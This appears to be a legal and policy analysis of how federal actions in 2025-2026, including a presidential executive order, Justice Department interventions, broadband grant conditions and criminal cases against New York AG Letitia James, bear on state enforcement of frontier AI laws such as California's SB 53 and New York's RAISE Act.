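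The department's second action concerned Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. xAI sued on July 29, and a judge refused its request to block the law. In August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the filing cited the December 2025 order. The department argued that Minnesota defined intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does, so the ban would cover a generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The next day, Minnesota AG Keith Ellison asked the court to dismiss xAI's suit.

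The White House had said it wouldn't target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Fake nude images are partly a child-safety problem, so an AG can't rely much on that assurance. The order's child-safety exception applies only to the proposed statute, not to the department's lawsuits.

Neither case provides a ready-made argument against the frontier AI laws, which do not concern discrimination or sexual images. But the cases show that the Justice Department can challenge a state law by supporting a company's lawsuit. The lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues suggested in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the Colorado intervention could encourage other challenges to state AI laws. A company that sued over SB 53 might now reasonably hope for federal support, and the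 department would avoid most of the work of bringing its own case.

### Why an executive order can't override SB 53

The executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge SB 53, but it can't cancel the law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to federal statutes, treaties and regulations that agencies adopt with authority from Congress. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. After Trump signed this one, major news outlets ran headlines claiming he had blocked state AI laws, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized them for getting basic civics wrong.

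The order also states that it is not intended to create rights enforceable in court. A developer facing a penalty under SB 53 therefore couldn't cite the order as a defense. Both the developer and the Justice Department would need to base a challenge to the law on a statute, a valid regulation or a constitutional argument.

### The arguments a federal lawsuit could use

The federal government's most natural claim is that a state AI law conflicts with federal law, but this claim is currently weak. Courts find preemption when Congress has ordered it, when federal rules leave no room for state ones, when it is impossible to obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. As of late October, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. A developer can publish a safety framework without breaking any known federal law. SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency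 Services accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, which makes a future conflict less likely.

The Justice Department could still argue that SB 53 obstructs federal policy, but that policy has to come from Congress, not only the president. The FTC's theory adds little, because telling the public about safety tests doesn't change a model's outputs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court refused to defer to a federal agency's claim that its drug-labeling rules overrode lawsuits under state law.

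An FCC regulation would be a bigger threat, since a valid regulation can preempt state law. But the FCC's authority covers communications, which probably does not include training an AI model. California has won a related dispute. After the FCC repealed federal net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, California passed its own, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block them in *ACA Connects v. Bonta*.

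The claim about interstate commerce is also weak. Courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as limiting state burdens on interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. They are most suspicious of laws that favor local companies. SB 53 applies the same rules to developers wherever they are based, and many of those it burdens are Californian. In March, Republican members of Congress led by Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy objected that the RAISE Act's reach made New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global. The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, which are mostly raised in other states.

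A challenger could still argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. New York's law is slightly more vulnerable to this argument than California's because its registration, fees and 72-hour deadline for incident reports add to what developers already do under SB 53. But a company with more than $500 million in revenue would struggle to show that these extra requirements seriously disrupt national trade.

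Free speech is probably the Justice Department's best argument, because the Ninth Circuit has already blocked some required risk reports. But the speech rights belong to developers, so a judge might question whether the federal government can sue over them by itself. A 1964 civil rights statute expressly lets the US attorney general join certain equal protection cases, such as those alleging racial discrimination, but it doesn't cover compelled speech. The department therefore has another reason to wait for a company to sue, then file a brief in its support.

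### How much broadband money is at stake

The order targets BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after states pay to build broadband networks. About $21 billion remained nationally in September 2026. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, originally allotted about $1.86 billion to California and $665 million to New York.

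California accepted $1.4 billion for construction in November (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). That leaves at most about $460 million of its allotment that it could lose over its AI laws. New York's entire allotment is $665 million, and it could lose only what remains after construction spending.

Both amounts could shrink further. In September NTIA decided to use some of the national remainder to connect additional homes and businesses. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) cites an estimate by Michael Santorelli of New York Law School that this could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, or 27% to 44% of that remainder. He assumed up to 1 million extra locations, while an NTIA presentation suggested about 477,000.

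NTIA has repeatedly postponed its decision on the rest:

- In March it delayed guidance on how states could spend the money and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).
- In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised the guidance within two months, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026).
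- On June 30 NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told Congress it would come "this summer" (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)).
- In September the agency announced only the plan for extra locations and put off other uses until it knew what that would cost.

The new plan allows up to 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal review. If each step takes the full time, the process will finish in June 2027. Keith (2026) found in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were still waiting at the end of September. The delay affects states with and without AI laws, so it isn't evidence that the administration has punished California or New York.

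### Limits on conditions for federal grants

Congress can attach conditions to money it gives states, but under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the leading Supreme Court case, the conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the program. An agency can add a condition only if Congress has given it the authority to do so. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from cities and counties that limited cooperation with immigration authorities, because Congress had not authorized that condition.

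Those limits would give California a good case against losing BEAD money over SB 53. Congress created the program in 2021 to expand internet access, which has little to do with AI developers' safety reports. To supply a link, the order requires Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the program. But the statute may give NTIA some freedom over leftover money, and a court would have to decide how much.

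California would have more trouble arguing that the amount is coercive. The Supreme Court found unlawful coercion in 2012 when states stood to lose Medicaid funding worth more than 10% of their budgets. Even the full $460 million is well under 1% of California's budget.

A dispute over net neutrality shows how California may respond to conditions on AI. Consumer advocates urged the state to refuse a $1.4 billion federal broadband grant, fearing its terms would nullify California's net neutrality law. The state took the money but said it still wanted to enforce the law. Two days later, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that NTIA had not changed its position. California may now have to risk its grant to enforce the law.

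NTIA can also use internet providers to police such terms. Telecompetitor's *NTIA tells BEAD subgrantees to flag states that alter required contract language* reported that NTIA told providers not to sign agreements that omit its required terms, and to report any state that tries to change them. If NTIA added a condition about AI laws, a state could not omit it unnoticed.

Losing the broadband money would hurt the governor and the state's broadband programs, not the AG's budget. It could still matter to an AG who wants to be governor, since $460 million is 460 times the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation. But AGs often respond to lost grants by suing. *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration for Terminating Funding* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced such a suit in October over more than $45 million for state unemployment insurance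 systems. Twelve other AGs and two governors joined California AG Rob Bonta in the suit.

### Preemption in Congress and the attorneys general's letters

Congress could bar states from enforcing their AI laws, which the executive order can't do. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When the proposal came up again that November, 36 attorneys general from both parties again wrote to Congress to oppose it. Trump signed the executive order the following month.

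In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House released a draft bill that would have replaced some of what SB 53 does. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would very likely have suspended SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but probably not general consumer protection laws such as California's UCL. Key members of both parties harshly criticized the draft.

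The White House was discussing a deal with Congress that would pair limits on some state AI laws with support for child online safety legislation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported on June 12 that there was no agreement or bill text. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI the same day, so the talks didn't stop those attorneys general from investigating.

On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 AGs asked congressional leaders to regulate AI immediately. They warned that recent incidents showed a possible threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) said the legislation should not preempt state AI regulation and should give state AGs full authority to enforce the federal rules.

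The drop in signers from 40 to 36 to 26 is poor evidence that the order frightened AGs, because the letters took different positions. The first two opposed a ban on state laws, a position any AG who values state power could support. The September letter also called for new federal regulation, which was harder for conservative AGs to support. Signing any of the three took little effort and did not commit an AG to enforcing SB 53. The September letter does show that AGs from both parties still opposed preemption nine months after the order.

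Democrats' victory in the November elections probably makes preemption on Trump's terms less likely in the next Congress. Congress could still pass a federal law that replaces some state rules in exchange for tougher safety requirements.

### New federal aims in late 2026

By autumn the administration was also taking on more AI oversight of its own. On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These commitments are voluntary, so they don't preempt state law.

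Trump also signed an executive order that day, but its legal effect on the states appears small. The law firm Arnold & Porter says the order tells federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" without changing the legal definition. In November the Justice Department created another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported that this task force would also be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Its stated job is to police the misuse of AI, whereas the January task force exists to challenge state laws.

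There is no sign that Trump has revoked the December 2025 order. The department cited it in August, and its instructions don't expire when agencies miss their deadlines. It isn't clear whether the November task force will take staff or attention away from suing states.

The administration's new interest in safety could make it less hostile to SB 53, since outside audits go further than anything California's law requires. That interest could also strengthen preemption arguments. If Congress turned the voluntary commitments into binding federal rules, companies would then have a federal law to cite against state requirements.

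### Whether the order has deterred attorneys general

The best evidence of deterrence would be an internal memo or public statement in which an AG cited the order as a reason not to sue. A delayed case would also count if records showed that the office had enough evidence but waited because of federal pressure. So would a narrower complaint, if lawyers had dropped a strong SB 53 claim to avoid a federal challenge. There is no known public evidence of any of these.

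AGs became more active against AI companies after the order. Bonta negotiated with OpenAI in 2025 but sued it in 2026. That same year, New York AG Letitia James led a multistate investigation of the company and created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. An AG who feared federal retaliation would be unlikely to bring a frontier AI case as prominent as Bonta's.

This comparison doesn't rule out deterrence, because the Hugging Face break-in gave AGs a reason to act that they didn't have in 2025, and they might have done more without the order. There is also no earlier period of SB 53 enforcement to compare with, since the law took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order. Any change in James's conduct would be especially hard to interpret, because federal prosecutors had charged her in October 2025.

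The lack of a public SB 53 case is only weak evidence that the order has deterred attorneys general. Suppose the average wait for a first case would be three years without deterrence and six years with it. Under the constant-chance model used for earlier technology laws, the probability of no case in 11 months would be about 74% without deterrence and 86% with it. An initial 50% belief in deterrence would therefore rise only to about 54%.

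Bonta's choice of claims is a stronger sign of federal influence. The White House's promise to leave consumer protection laws alone would cover California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which would also be more likely to survive a federal statute aimed at AI development. But he could have chosen the UCL because he needed an injunction.

Bonta also had little reason to fear another dispute with the administration, since his office had already sued it dozens of times. The order may put more pressure on Republican AGs, who have to consider the president's influence over their voters and donors. Even so, seven of them sued OpenAI in October.

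The evidence is therefore consistent with federal pressure having a modest effect at most. The pressure may have made older state laws more attractive than SB 53, but it did not stop AGs from investigating or suing frontier developers.

### Pressure on legislatures

Colorado is better evidence of deterrence because the state backed down. Its legislature replaced the 2024 law within weeks of the Justice Department's intervention, before the law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. The timing makes it plausible that the lawsuit helped the law's opponents.

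The federal government was only one source of pressure. Companies had criticized Colorado's law heavily from the start, and the state had already delayed it before Trump signed the order. xAI had sued before the Justice Department joined the case. Legislators' private messages from April and May could show whether they feared losing the lawsuit or were mostly finishing a revision they already wanted.

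The administration has also influenced legislatures in less visible ways. Axios reported in April that the White House was contacting lawmakers in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. These contacts leave no court record, so a count of lawsuits would understate the administration's influence.

Other states continued to legislate on AI after the order. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that ABC News cited. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a frontier AI law that requires independent audits. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the federal threat, calling Illinois "pretty independent".

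Federal pressure can work better on a legislature than on an AG because lawmakers can change a bill before anyone has to defend it in court. An AG has to work with the law they pass. Through 2029, Colorado's AG must give companies a chance to fix violations of the state's new law before seeking penalties. If federal pressure leads a legislature to add such a restriction, enforcement could fall for years, even under an AG who is eager to sue.

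## Federal criminal cases against state attorneys general

A federal criminal case threatens an attorney general personally but doesn't change the state's laws. If the Justice Department sued over SB 53, California would pay for the defense, and a court could strike down part of the law. An attorney general facing criminal charges could lose their career, savings and possibly their freedom, and leaving office wouldn't end the case.

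New York AG Letitia James, who will enforce the RAISE Act from January, is the only state AG the Justice Department is known to have charged since President Trump returned to office. No known federal criminal inquiry into a state AG concerns AI, so these cases would affect enforcement of frontier AI laws only if they make AGs more cautious or more defiant in general.

### The charges against James

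On October 9, 2025, a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted James for bank fraud and making false statements to a financial institution. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. James*, the indictment alleged that she got a better mortgage by calling a Norfolk house a second home, when she had rented it to a family of three. Prosecutors put the benefit at about $19,000 over the life of the loan. A felony conviction would have removed her from office under New York law.

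*Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, describes how the case began. Erik Siebert, the district's chief federal prosecutor, had reportedly told senior officials that he doubted the case against James. He resigned on September 19, hours after Trump told reporters he wanted Siebert out. The next day Trump posted a message to "Pam" (Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general) that called James and other opponents "guilty as hell" and demanded action. Two days later Bondi appointed Lindsey Halligan, a former White House aide who had never been a prosecutor, to replace Siebert. Halligan presented the case to the grand jury alone, 17 days after her appointment.

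James pleaded not guilty and sought dismissal, arguing mainly that Halligan had no authority to bring the case and that the prosecution was vindictive and selective. A defendant claiming vindictiveness generally has to show that prosecutors acted out of hostility and would not have brought charges without it. A defendant claiming selective prosecution has to show that the government chose her for an improper reason and did not prosecute others in similar situations.

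*United States v. James*, a list of filings kept by the criminal defense lawyers' association NACDL, shows what each side gave the judge. James submitted a collection of Trump's public statements about her. The Justice Department responded with her loan and insurance applications and a tax form. It also submitted examples of small theft and fraud cases from the same district, presumably to show that it prosecutes minor fraud by people Trump has never mentioned.

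### The dismissal and the appeal

Judge Cameron Currie dismissed the indictment on November 24, 2025, ruling that Bondi had appointed Halligan unlawfully. Federal law lets the US attorney general fill a vacant US attorney's post for 120 days, after which the district's judges choose a temporary replacement. Siebert's 120 days had run out in May, so Currie held that the power to appoint had passed to the judges. Bondi had tried to approve Halligan's work retroactively, but Currie ruled that this could not validate an indictment obtained by someone with no lawful authority.

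The dismissal left the department free to charge James again under a properly appointed prosecutor, as the ABA Journal noted. The department tried twice in December, and grand juries refused to indict her both times, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. appealing decision tossing James Comey, Letitia James cases*. Grand juries rarely refuse, since they usually hear only the prosecution's evidence and need to find only probable cause. The two refusals suggest that the evidence was weak, but they don't show why the department wanted to charge James.

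The department also appealed. At a hearing on September 15, 2026, its lawyer called the problem a mere "error in the title" and urged the judges to respect the original grand jury's decision (Naham, 2026, *Appeals court mentions Judge Cannon as Trump DOJ tries to revive Comey*). Two of the three judges seemed to agree with James that the improper appointment doomed the case, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. As of early December 2026, no ruling is known, and James faces no active charges.

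The government could indict James again until about August 2030, when she will be in the last months of the term that starts in January. It has ten years to charge these bank crimes, and the loan dates from August 2020.

### The subpoenas to James's office

The Justice Department also demanded records from the AG's office. On August 5, 2025, John Sarcone, who was running the US attorney's office in northern New York, served the AG's office with two grand jury subpoenas. One concerned the AG's civil fraud case against Trump and his business associates, and the other concerned the AG's case against the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group. State courts had found against the defendants in both cases.

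The subpoenas covered "any and all documents" about each case, according to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (Schofield, 2025). The opinion quotes a newspaper report that federal investigators wanted to know whether James's office had violated the rights of Trump or others. The office asked the court to cancel the subpoenas, arguing that they were retaliation, intruded on the state's sovereignty, and came from a man who had no authority to issue them.

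Judge Lorna Schofield canceled the subpoenas in January 2026 and barred Sarcone from the investigations. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld both decisions by two votes to one on August 21 (*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 2026). The grand jury's term had ended in March, so the subpoenas were already unenforceable. But the rulings don't prevent a lawfully appointed prosecutor from requesting new ones.

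### What the judges left undecided

No court has ruled on whether the Justice Department was retaliating against James. Judge Jamar Walker was due to hear her argument that the prosecution was vindictive on December 5, 2025, but Currie dismissed the case on November 24. In the subpoena case, neither Schofield nor the appeals court decided the retaliation claim.

Schofield came closest to commenting on motive. She wrote that the executive branch acts unlawfully when it skirts limits set by Congress and then subjects "political adversaries to criminal investigations", as quoted in Fox News' *Federal judge disqualifies US attorney, tosses subpoenas targeting NY AG Letitia James*. That describes whom the government investigated, but her legal reason for canceling the subpoenas was Sarcone's appointment.

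Trump's post is unusually direct evidence that he wanted James prosecuted. It doesn't settle whether the charges were false, because officials can be hostile to someone who broke the law. Trump's supporters make a similar accusation against James, who campaigned in 2018 on a promise to investigate him. In September 2026 a prosecutor alleged that a bureau chief in her office had directed staff to target Trump, his platform Truth Social and others without a credible reason (DiMella, 2026, *Deleted email details alleged Trump-targeting push inside Letitia James’ office*). No court is known to have tested that allegation.

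If the appeals court revives the indictment, the trial judge will probably have to decide whether the prosecution was vindictive. The courts may never decide that question if James wins the appeal.

### New Jersey and Texas

New Jersey's case is closer to a policy dispute. In April 2025 Alina Habba, Trump's former personal lawyer and then New Jersey's interim US attorney, announced on television that she was investigating Governor Phil Murphy and AG Matthew Platkin. She said she was concerned about the state's limits on police cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, and called the announcement a warning to everybody. A federal appeals court had upheld those limits in 2021. No charges against Platkin are known. In December 2025 the same court ruled that Habba was serving unlawfully, as the New York attorney general's office pointed out to Schofield.

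A week after Habba's announcement, Platkin sued the messaging company Discord over its claims about children's safety. His staff must have prepared most of that case earlier, but the investigation didn't stop him from filing it. He left office in January 2026 and later helped represent the nonprofits suing five AI developers.

Republican Ken Paxton of Texas spent much longer under federal investigation. In 2020, eight of his senior aides told the FBI they believed he had taken bribes and abused his office to help a real estate developer. Paxton denied wrongdoing, and the Texas Senate acquitted him of related impeachment charges in 2023. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Justice Department decided not to prosecute him.

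The accusations came from Paxton's own staff and concerned alleged personal corruption rather than how he enforced the law. But his case shows that an AG can pursue large technology cases under that kind of pressure. Paxton sued Google over advertising in December 2020, about two months after the aides went to the FBI. He also brought and settled the biometric case against Meta while the federal inquiry was open.

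### How a criminal case could affect AI enforcement

Legal bills are the most concrete burden. At least six private lawyers joined James's defense within a month of the indictment. New York's 2025 budget made up to $10 million available for the legal costs of state officials under federal investigation, but it isn't clear how much of her defense this covered. Even a witness can face large bills. In 2025 California AG Rob Bonta's campaign reported paying about $468,000 for lawyers while he assisted a federal corruption investigation in Oakland, though it said he was not a target. That equals about 48 donations at California's legal maximum, so an AG who pays lawyers from campaign money has much less to spend on the next election.

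Defending a case also takes time. The docket in James's case had reached 140 entries in 46 days when her indictment was dismissed. The staff who investigate AI companies had no part in that case, but an AG usually approves major lawsuits personally and may put off a difficult decision while preparing for trial. The subpoenas affected the office more directly. Its solicitor general, who handles appeals, worked alongside a private firm on the dispute over them, which lasted just over a year. If the office had lost, staff would have had to search several years of records.

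It is harder to measure whether these cases have made other AGs more cautious. James had sued Trump personally, which few AGs have done, so others may reasonably think an AI case would not put them in the same danger. Bonta's office has sued the administration dozens of times, and the Justice Department has not charged him. Platkin's experience is more worrying for an AG who enforces an AI law, because Habba investigated him over a state policy that the administration opposed.

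Enforcing a valid state law is not a crime, however, so a prosecutor would need some other accusation, such as one about a mortgage. An AG with complicated finances may therefore be at greater risk than one who has sued the administration more often. The risk may fall from January, when Democrats will control Congress and can question officials about such cases. PBS News' *Trump's Justice Department faces a new era of scrutiny* (2026) says the Republican Congress had left the department unchecked.

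Fear of prosecution also affects people other than the target. Fifty-eight former state AGs from both parties asked to file a brief supporting James's vindictiveness motion. Their support shows that they took the threat to the office seriously, but they no longer make enforcement decisions. A sitting AG who privately decided to avoid the administration's attention would have no reason to announce it.

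Being prosecuted can instead help an AG politically. After her indictment was dismissed, James said she remained "fearless in the face of these baseless charges", according to AP's *New York AG Letitia James speaks out after federal indictment dismissed* (2025). A year later, her share of the vote in early returns was about ten points above her 2022 result. The charges may have helped her with Democratic voters, but Democrats in general did well in 2026.

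Even if voters did reward James's defiance, they were rewarding her for opposing Trump, which she can do more directly by suing his administration than by suing an AI company. In late November, her office and 21 other AGs sued over a federal housing rule (James, 2026, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*). An AI case would bring the same reward only if voters saw the company as an ally of the president, or if the administration tried to stop the case.

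### James's technology cases before and after the indictment

| Date | Action | Stage of the federal cases |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Sued Meta with dozens of other states over children's safety | Before the subpoenas |
| October 2024 | Sued TikTok over harm to young users | Before the subpoenas |
| August 13, 2025 | Sued the company behind the payment service Zelle over fraud | Eight days after the subpoenas |
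| November 5, 2025 | Issued an alert about a new law on prices set by algorithms | Under indictment |
| February 2026 | Sued the game company Valve over alleged gambling | After the dismissal, appeal pending |
| June 12, 2026 | Led a coalition of states that subpoenaed OpenAI | Appeal pending |
| September 2026 | Asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices | Appeal pending |
| November 17, 2026 | Announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act | Appeal pending |

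The cases selected here show no obvious retreat by James. She brought technology cases before and after the indictment, and her work on AI grew in 2026. She led the OpenAI investigation while the government was trying to revive the charges, which suggests that the prosecution did not frighten her away from AI companies.

But nobody can know what she would have done without the indictment. She might have subpoenaed OpenAI sooner, or sued it by now. Some of the work she made public after October 2025 probably began earlier, and the Zelle suit must have been nearly ready when the subpoenas arrived. Her office's AI work probably also grew for other reasons, since it had to prepare for the RAISE Act and concern about chatbots was rising nationwide.

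James's response is also a poor guide to how other AGs would react. She had been fighting Trump in court for years before the indictment, so she was probably harder to intimidate than most. The charges lasted less than seven weeks, and a pending appeal is a milder threat than a trial date, so an AG who had to stand trial might behave differently.

A better study would cover many AGs and compare how often those more exposed to federal pressure opened investigations of AI companies before and after October 2025. It would need to include nonpublic investigations, because a cautious AG is more likely to not open a case than to drop one that voters already know about.
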